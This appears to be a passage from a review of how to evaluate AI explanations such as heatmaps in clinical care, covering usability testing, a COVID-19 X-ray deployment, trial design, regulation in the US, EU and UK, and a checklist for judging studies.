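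*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of usability testing. At a Danish online clinic for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobias, nine psychologists screen applicants using questionnaires. Five of them tried a model on four fictional applicants. The model predicts which treatment an applicant needs. It shows the probability of each treatment as a shape that widens when the prediction is less certain, and lists the questionnaire answers that count for and against that treatment.

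The sessions revealed practical faults, such as a bar chart that made some scores look worse than others only because their scales were longer. An explanation also helped with one fictional applicant, whose low scores on every questionnaire had puzzled the screeners. It pointed to a single answer, in which the applicant reported having a phobia, and several screeners realised they had missed it.

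The screeners would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but one objected to letting it turn anybody away. They also wanted a check for suicide risk, and all five objected that the model couldn't read what applicants had written in their own words. These conditions are more useful to a developer than a trust score because each can become a requirement for the next version. But the study can't show whether the screeners would keep to these conditions when faced with a long queue of real applicants. One said they trusted the model more after using it because it agreed with them, but agreement would build trust even if both were wrong.

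The supervised live stage tests whether clinicians respond at all. *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry* describes a calculator that searched health records for patients at risk of psychosis and prompted their clinicians to consider a referral. Clinicians answered 89 of 115 prompts (77%), but only 33 of those answers were to the first email, and 30 came only after a phone call. Including the patient's name instead of an ID number raised the email response rate from 38% to 59%.

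This stage should also test the trial's procedures. The pilot in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* counted how many alerts the software triggered each month and how many clinicians it randomised correctly.

If few clinicians use an explanation, a trial can be too small to detect its benefit. Suppose a heatmap helps doctors who look at it reject 10 percentage points more of the AI's wrong predictions. If only 40% of doctors look at it, the average gain falls to 4 points, and the trial needs about six times as many doctors to detect it. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a related circular problem in which clinicians won't adopt an AI without a convincing trial, but the trial can't be convincing unless they use the AI.

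### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few times doctors have used AI heatmaps with real patients. On 25 March 2020, twelve days after the US government declared a COVID-19 emergency, two emergency departments in San Diego began displaying a coloured copy of each frontal chest X-ray beside the original. The colour at each point showed the model's estimated probability, from 0% to 100%, that the lung there was consolidated. In earlier tests, the model had detected 83% of pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 73% of X-rays without it.

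Over the following weeks, the software analysed 1,855 films. Research assistants, working remotely to avoid infection, asked physicians three quick questions about 202 of the films. Forty-five physicians answered, 24 of them senior and 21 in training.

| Physicians' answers | Films (of 202) |
| --- | --- |
| The heatmap was easy to use | 178 |
| It contributed to a decision | 41 |
| It contributed to the treatment plan | 12 |
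| It contributed to the choice of tests | 11 |
| It contributed to how long the patient stayed in the department | 11 |
| It contributed to the final diagnosis | 6 |
| It contributed to admitting or discharging the patient | 4 |

Physicians in the study by Carlile and colleagues credited the heatmap with influencing a diagnosis on 3% of films and some decision on 20%. It is the most prominent of the four studies that Ud Din and colleagues list as finding no effect on decisions. They describe it as a deployment of Grad-CAM heatmaps in which physicians did not change their diagnoses, but the original article doesn't support that description. Carlile and colleagues didn't record diagnoses before and after the heatmap appeared, and they had no comparison group. The heatmap was also the model's prediction itself, drawn point by point, rather than a Grad-CAM explanation, so the study couldn't have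 separated the effect of an explanation from that of a prediction.

The effect may have been limited because the advice wasn't good enough. The model wrongly flagged about 27 of every 100 films without pneumonia, and its developers had trained it on older X-rays because no public collection of COVID-19 films existed yet. The heatmap may also have come too late, since it took four minutes on average to generate and emergency physicians read films quickly. Or the physicians may have already decided what to do, since during an outbreak many would test and isolate a patient with a fever and a cough whatever the film looked like.

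It is also unclear whether 20% is low, because physicians had little reason to change their decisions if the heatmap mostly matched their own reading. Several physicians said the heatmap had revealed faint shadows they had missed or led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive. These reports are encouraging, but the 202 films were a convenience sample, physicians could decline to answer, and people are not always aware of what influenced them.

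Two additions to the study would have helped to choose between these possibilities. The software could have recorded when each heatmap appeared and when the physician placed the first order. If physicians responded to heatmaps that arrived before the order and ignored later ones, timing was the problem. Physicians could also have noted their first impression of each film, so that the researchers could look separately at films where the heatmap disagreed with that impression. If physicians ignored the heatmaps on those films even when they arrived before the order, they probably found the advice unconvincing.

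### Randomising patients, doctors or wards

A live trial can randomise individual patients. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the health-record software randomised patients with acute kidney injury who were taking certain drugs. For half of them, any clinician who opened the order screen saw a warning. For the others, the software logged an alert but did not display it.

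With silent logging, the software records when it would have shown its output but hides that output from the clinician. This identifies comparison patients by the same rule, and at the same moment, as patients whose clinicians see the output. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* used silent logging to test alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when they saw the alert and in 2.3% when the software hid it. In a trial of explanations, the software would compute a heatmap for every patient but show it for only half of them.

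The weakness of randomising patients is contamination, in which one arm affects the other, much like carryover in a crossover study. Suppose doctors who have never seen a heatmap reject 50% of wrong predictions. Doctors in the trial see heatmaps for half their patients and reject 60% of wrong predictions for those patients. They also reject 54% for the other half, because they have learned from the heatmaps. The measured gain would be 6 percentage points, although the full gain is 10.

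*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used a design that can measure contamination, although its AI was a chatbot for patients. The researchers randomly assigned 117 physicians to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. They also randomised the exposed physicians' patients, who made 5,838 visits with access to the chatbot and 5,828 without. The unexposed physicians' patients made 6,010 visits, all without access. Comparing the exposed physicians' visits without the chatbot with the unexposed physicians' visits shows whether physicians treated patients differently because other patients had used it.

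Randomising doctors prevents this kind of learning from crossing between arms, but doctors talk to each other and share patients. In the heart-failure trial, 216 clinicians saw alerts about only 145 admissions. If doctors from both arms treat the same patient, the team needs a rule for which arm the patient belongs to, such as the arm of the first doctor who opened the film.

Randomising whole wards or clinics best limits contamination between trial arms but needs many more patients, because patients on one ward tend to receive similar care. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the trial needs about five times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial in 28 clinics that compared two alert designs. The researchers recorded which buttons clinicians clicked and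 checked the answers against patients' charts. This is a useful model for a trial of explanations, which would also vary only what appears on the screen.

In a stepped rollout, every ward starts with the prediction alone, and wards switch to the heatmap one at a time in random order. Hospitals like this because every ward eventually gets the new version. But each ward uses the heatmap only after a period without it, so the analysis has to account for anything else that changed over time, such as the arrival of winter. In the heart-failure trial, for example, doctors' strikes affected 21 of the 153 days, and clinicians enrolled only one patient on those days. A stepped rollout also commits the hospital to installing heatmaps everywhere before it knows whether they help, which is hard to justify on present evidence.

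### Consent, safety and software updates

Clinicians are participants in such a trial because researchers measure their decisions. They should be able to refuse without their managers finding out. Patient consent is harder because requiring it from everyone would exclude people too ill to give it, who are often the patients for whom a mistake matters most. An ethics committee may waive individual consent if both versions of the screen carry little extra risk and the hospital could reasonably use either. The hospital should still tell patients about the trial and let them keep their data out of it. In San Diego, an institutional review board approved the heatmaps, which appeared on screen with the label "for investigational use only".

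Someone independent of the developers needs to watch for harm during the trial. If a patient in either arm dies or is admitted to intensive care after a wrong prediction, reviewers should examine the case within days. They should also track the model's accuracy, because a new scanner or disease can lower it for all patients.

The simplest way to handle updates is to freeze the model and the explanation until the trial ends. If a fault makes an update unavoidable, the team should install it in both arms on the same day, record the version beside every prediction, and report results from before and after the update separately. Updating one arm first would mix the effect of the explanation with that of a better model.

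A change to the explanation alone is more serious, because the trial is then testing something new. The team should pause, repeat the computer checks, and treat the new version as a separate comparison. Retraining the model can have the same effect, because it can also change the heatmaps. Changes in delivery matter too. When the heart-failure researchers amended their protocol partway through, the median number of alerts per patient fell from 12 to 6.

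### Months of use

The imaging studies don't show what happens after the first few sessions. Ud Din and colleagues found that none of the 51 had examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on the AI, whether they tire of explanations, or whether they lose skill. The gap extends beyond imaging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most had used short-term measures of task performance. Only four of the 26 studies about treatment judged success by patients' clinical outcomes.

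A doctor who sees ten predictions a shift from a model that is right 90% of the time encounters about one mistake per shift, and may never learn which prediction was wrong. Without that feedback, the doctor's trust in the model could grow because nothing seems to go wrong. Explanations could slow that growth by exposing some of the mistakes, or speed it up by making every prediction look well founded. Doctors might also stop looking at heatmaps, and any early benefit would then fade.

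A trial can test whether heatmaps improve or weaken doctors' unaided reading. Doctors in both arms could read a set of films without AI before the trial, and comparable sets after six and twelve months. Compared with the prediction-only arm, unaided accuracy should rise if the heatmaps teach doctors where to look, and fall if doctors rely on the heatmaps instead of searching the films themselves. The start-and-stop design that Wang and Baiocchi propose would also show how the benefit changes with practice.

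A tool may also affect doctors after they stop using it. The chatbot experiment ended in July 2025, and its researchers examined physicians' practice again from October to December. A similar follow-up could show how doctors cope when a hospital withdraws explanations they are used to.

### A trial of the explanation alone

No published trial in live care appears to have varied only the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues searched up to November 2025 and found four imaging studies in live clinical settings, none of them a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still lists a trial that isolates the explanation as future work, and suggests a third arm that adds the model's uncertainty to the explanation.

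For the pneumonia model, a two-arm trial could look like this:

| Element | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | Emergency departments in several hospitals, at night, before a radiologist reads the film |
| Arms | The probability alone, or the same probability with its heatmap |
| Unit of randomisation | The doctor |
| Primary outcome | Share of wrong predictions that the doctor rejects |
| Limit on harm | Largest acceptable fall in the share of right predictions that the doctor accepts |
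| Length | Six months, with unaided tests before and after |

The unit of randomization is the doctor, to limit contamination between study arms. The primary outcome is based on the working diagnosis that the doctor enters before the radiologist's report arrives. Antibiotic prescribing is a secondary outcome because doctors also prescribe antibiotics for other infections.

The trial also needs to establish which predictions were wrong. A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's output reports every film as usual. A panel then reviews each film where the report and the prediction disagree, and a random sample of the rest. The panel uses later scans and test results but doesn't know which arm of the trial the doctor was in.

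Suppose doctors reject half the wrong predictions without a heatmap, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 60% with one. If each doctor sees 20 wrong predictions and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.1, the trial needs about 112 doctors and 22,400 films. The invented hospital takes fewer films than that in a year, most of them when a radiologist is available, so several hospitals would have to take part. Checking that any harm stays within the strict limit worked out earlier, about 1.1 percentage points, could require a much larger trial.

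An independent committee would review the results once, halfway through the trial. It would stop the trial if doctors with heatmaps had missed significantly more confirmed pneumonias than doctors without them, at the usual 5% level. It would stop early for benefit only if the p-value for the primary outcome was below 0.001 and harm had stayed within its limit, because early results often overstate benefits. If the model's accuracy fell below 85% in any month, the hospitals would switch off the predictions in both arms until the team found the cause.

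## What regulators, hospitals and journals ask for

A company can sell AI with heatmaps in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without running a trial like this one. Some rules require companies to give clinicians information about the basis for a prediction, but not to show that this information improves decisions. Hospitals don't have to use a product just because a company is allowed to sell it.

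| Product | Does the law require an explanation? | Must the company show that the explanation improves decisions? | Who decides on use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US decision-support software exempt from device rules | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation | No, though some products need usability testing | Hospitals and clinicians |
| US device, such as a chest X-ray model | No general requirement | No, the evidence concerns the whole device | Hospitals, once the FDA allows its sale |
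| EU medical device with high-risk AI | From August 2028, users must be able to interpret the output | No, the evidence concerns the whole device | Hospitals, once the device has its CE mark |
| UK medical device | No general requirement | No, the evidence concerns the whole device | NHS organisations, with advice from NICE |

### The United States

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a written radiology report. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to independently review the basis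 for each recommendation.

The pneumonia model does not qualify, whatever explanation it gives, because it analyses an X-ray. Software that ranks antidepressants using a patient's written record might qualify.

For software to meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also point out anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing test result. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs shows the oncologist which clinical studies the ranking relies on, how strong each study is, and which ones best match the patient.

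None of this requires a heatmap or a feature score. Much of the information the FDA recommends concerns the software in general, although the agency says clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data even when nobody can explain the model's output. That would help a doctor notice that the training data included few patients over 80, but it wouldn't reveal that a particular prediction depended on the "portable" label.

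Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, increases when a decision is urgent. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore escape device regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical", so a company with a tool for emergency doctors can't be sure whether its tool counts.

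The FDA expects only modest evidence for this criterion. Under its nonbinding guidance, developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. A company could therefore describe its algorithm clearly without ever finding out whether reading the description improves anyone's decisions.

Software that counts as a device faces stricter rules, but these also concern the product as a whole. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For some kinds, such as software that helps radiologists judge a suspicious lesion, the FDA expects companies to test whether the device improves readers' performance. Its 2022 guidance on reader studies describes comparing reading with the software to conventional reading without it. Companies have no reason to add an arm in which readers see only the prediction for that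 comparison, so a heatmap can go on sale with a study that didn't isolate its effect.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers performance validation and usability evaluation in separate appendices. This separation is sensible because a device can pass one evaluation and fail the other.

### The European Union

Medical AI in the EU comes under two laws: the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems will cover most AI that helps with diagnosis. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start of those requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that lawmakers decided not to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, so manufacturers will have to comply with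 both laws. The European Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

A device on sale before August 2028 will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly, and this deadline may apply to products used in some public hospitals.

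Article 13 is one of two articles in the EU AI Act that deal directly with explanations. In the European Commission's current text, it requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A pneumonia model without heatmaps could probably comply if its instructions made clear, for example, that about 80% of patients with a score near 0.80 had pneumonia in testing.

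Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account.

Being aware of automation bias doesn't protect people from it. Suppose 95 of 100 doctors say they know the AI can mislead them, but they still accept 60% of its wrong predictions. An inspector who relied on a questionnaire would miss the problem that a reader study would reveal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements of this kind. Reliance measures from reader studies would be a reasonable test, but the Act doesn't specify what share of wrong predictions people should catch.

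It is also unclear how much of this a manufacturer can control. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between the AI's provider and the organisation that deploys it. The provider designs the heatmap and writes the warning, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has to look at them.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as deciding who gets public benefits. An AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so a patient whose doctor relied on the pneumonia model couldn't use this right. The list does include emergency triage, and the European Commission gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing any diagnostic function. A patient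 who waited too long because of such a system could ask the hospital what part the AI had played and what the main elements of the decision were, and a feature-score chart might not answer either question.

The postponement didn't change the starting date of Article 86. But the article depends on Annex III systems being classified as high-risk, which now begins on 2 December 2027. The article therefore probably has little practical effect before then.

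The Medical Device Regulation still governs evidence from patients and clinicians. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how that regulation fits with the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory's commentary, also titled *MDCG 2025-6*, clinical evaluation remains central and has to support the device's safety, performance and clinical benefit. Mondaq's *EU New Guidance on the Interplay Between Medical Device Regulations* notes that the AI Act adds no requirements for clinical investigations. If a pneumonia model with heatmaps helps doctors, the manufacturer can use that result without showing that the heatmaps contributed. But the Medical Device Regulation prohibits misleading claims about a device's performance, so a company that advertises its heatmaps as helping doctors catch errors should have a study that tested that claim.

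### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the ordinary device rules. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published principles that advise developers to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together. In 2024 they published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices, which recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. A team that follows both sets will test its software with clinicians, but neither is legally binding. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, so the requirements may change.

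The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use. It asks for more evidence for digital products that could do more harm, and its framework puts diagnostic software in the most demanding tier. In 2023, NICE assessed AI that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer and found too little evidence to recommend it for routine use. It wanted research on how the software affects clinicians' decisions, reporting times and referrals for CT scans. A reader study would partly answer the question about clinicians' decisions.

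### What usability testing can show

IEC 62366-1 is the international standard for usability engineering in medical devices, and manufacturers commonly use it to support approval. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, lists the user mistakes that could harm someone, and designs the screen to prevent them. It runs small formative tests to find problems while the design can still change, then a final summative test to check that people can use the finished version safely.

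For the pneumonia model, one such mistake would be taking red on the heatmap to mean "disease here". In the summative test, emergency doctors might open a past patient's heatmap and tell the tester what the red area means. The FDA calls much the same work "human factors", and its guidance recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users.

Fifteen doctors are enough to discover common problems. If 15% of all doctors would misread the heatmap's colours, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 15 will. But fifteen is too few to measure how common a problem is. Even if none of them misreads the heatmap, that result is compatible with up to 18% of all doctors misreading it.

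Usability tests don't usually measure the accuracy of diagnoses, and 15 doctors would rarely be enough if they did. If the doctors' scores varied as much as those found among US radiologists, and each doctor read 50 films with the heatmap and 50 without, a study of that size could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 7 percentage points. A doctor can also understand a heatmap and still be too easily persuaded by it. If all 15 explained the colours correctly but followed the model's wrong predictions more often than before, the product would pass the usability test while making diagnosis worse.

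### What hospitals and payers weigh

Hospitals that look for published evidence often find little. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, examined 100 AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence beyond accuracy, such as effects on diagnosis or treatment. A later count of 173 products found some peer-reviewed evidence for about two-thirds, up from 36%.

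US records have similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance testing, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication about safety and efficacy. A company may have tested clinicians without publishing the results, so these figures don't show how often testing happens. They also concern whole products, and the share that tested an explanation separately must be smaller. A hospital that wants this evidence will usually have to ask the company for it.

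Professional societies have published advice for buyers. *To buy or not to buy* (2021), by Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues, sets out the ECLAIR guidelines, which group questions for radiology departments under five headings: relevance; performance and validation; usability and integration; regulation and law; and finance and support. Explanations have no heading of their own. This is consistent with the survey in which most radiologists said they would accept a model without explanations if it consistently performed as well as they did, although the guidelines don't formally rank the topics.

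Accuracy probably deserves its place ahead of explanations. In the invented hospital, a heatmap that raised the share of wrong predictions doctors reject from 50% to 60% would avoid 200 errors a year. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 92% without heatmaps would avoid just as many, provided doctors accepted all its right predictions. If the heatmap raised the rejection rate for wrong predictions by only one percentage point, it would avoid as many errors as a 0.2-point gain in accuracy. The hospital can also check a model's accuracy by running it silently on its own films, whereas the reader study planned earlier needed about 130 doctors to measure a 10-point gain from the heatmap.

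Workflow comes before explanations because a heatmap that arrives after the doctor has decided, or that requires a separate login, won't affect the decision.

Liability is harder to weigh because an explanation could help or hurt a doctor in court. Suppose a doctor accepts a prediction of pneumonia although the heatmap marks only the corner of the X-ray, and the patient comes to harm. The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor ignored a visible warning. Without the heatmap, the lawyer might argue that the doctor trusted a number nobody could explain. Blackman and Veerapen dispute the second argument, denying that using unexplained AI is a failure of due diligence. They compare such AI with clinical practice guidelines, which doctors usually follow without checking every study behind them. The comparison is fair for a well-validated model, though it assumes that somebody has checked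 the evidence.

Payers mostly want to know whether a product improves care or saves money. In 2020, the US programme Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for software that alerts stroke specialists to a suspected blocked artery. The argument for paying was that the alerts got patients treated sooner. A company that wanted to charge more for a version with heatmaps would need comparable evidence that the heatmaps improve care or save money.

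### What published studies leave out

Hospitals and journals can't judge a study that doesn't report its methods. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated AI explanations.

| Feature of the study | Papers (of 42) |
| --- | --- |
| Explanation's appearance shown clearly | 37 |
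| Study's own interface described only in words | 21 |
| Unclear whether the study took place online or in person | 29 |
| Participants' pay not discussed | 38 |
| No real decision about a patient's case | 24 |
| No statistical test of the results | 29 |
| Preregistered | 0 |

Each of these omissions can hide a reason for the result, even those that look trivial. Without a picture of the study's screen, a reader can't tell whether the prediction was equally prominent in every arm. If participants worked online and unsupervised, some may have rushed or looked up the answers. Pay can also affect the result. Babakov and colleagues found one paper that rewarded participants with co-authorship, which gave them an interest in the explanation's success.

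Half of the 42 papers reported a positive effect, 14 reported a mixed one and only one reported an effect that was not positive. Seven of the nine papers that compared the researchers' own new method with existing ones reported success. Only two of the 41 papers in the same breakdown compared AI with explanations against AI without them; one reported a positive effect and the other a mixed one.

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should contain, and many journals ask authors to follow them. Different guidelines suit different stages of testing.

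| Stage | Guideline | What researchers report | What to add for an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer checks and reader studies | CLIX-M (2025) | The explanation's purpose, and its clinical, decision and model attributes | Results from the prediction-only arm |
| Small supervised live evaluation | DECIDE-AI (2022) | Who used the AI and how, its errors, any harm, and changes made along the way | How often clinicians looked at the explanation, and when |
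| Plan for a randomised trial | SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The AI's version, inputs and outputs, and how they will inform decisions | Pictures of the screen in every arm |
| Results of a randomised trial | CONSORT-AI (2020) | The same details for the completed trial, and an analysis of the AI's errors | Results separately for right and wrong predictions |

CLIX-M is the only one of the four designed for explanations, so it is worth using alongside the others at every stage. Following a guideline improves how a study is reported but doesn't fix a flawed design. For example, a team could follow CONSORT-AI exactly in a trial that had no prediction-only arm.

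### A checklist for judging a study

A hospital committee, journal reviewer or regulator can use the checks below on any study that claims an explanation helps clinicians. A study without a prediction-only arm can't support a claim about the explanation, even if it passes every other check. Missing details about pay or location are usually a reason to ask the authors about them, not to reject the paper.

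| Check | Flaw it catches |
| --- | --- |
| The paper names the users, the decision, the outcome and the smallest worthwhile effect | An aim so vague that almost any result counts as success |
| The explanation passed faithfulness checks on this model | A heatmap that would look the same if the model had learned nothing |
| One arm saw the same predictions without the explanation | Credit for the prediction going to the explanation |
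| Chance decided who saw the explanation, or in which order | Practice that looks like a benefit |
| The cases include enough of the model's own mistakes | An AI that is always right, which rewards copying |
| Results appear separately for right and wrong predictions | A good average that hides over-reliance |
| The explanations came from the method itself | Hand-drawn explanations that are more convincing than real ones |
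| No case came from the training data, and the experts who set the right answers hadn't seen the AI's output | An AI that seems more accurate than it is |
| The clinicians resemble the intended users and come from several hospitals | A result that holds only for specialists, or for one department |
| The analysis treats both clinicians and cases as samples | A confidence interval that is too narrow |
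| The main outcome is the quality of decisions | Trust or preference presented as a clinical benefit |
| The authors registered their plan before collecting data | A favourable outcome chosen after the fact |
| The paper gives dropouts and exclusions for each arm | Confused or impatient clinicians disappearing from the results |
| Confidence intervals appear beside the smallest worthwhile gain and the limit on harm | "No significant difference" presented as proof of safety |
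| The paper shows every arm's screen and reports training, location and pay | Differences between arms, or incentives, that could explain the result |
| The setting matches the claim | A reader study presented as evidence about live care |
| The hospital would get the same version of the model and explanation | Evidence about a product that is no longer on sale |
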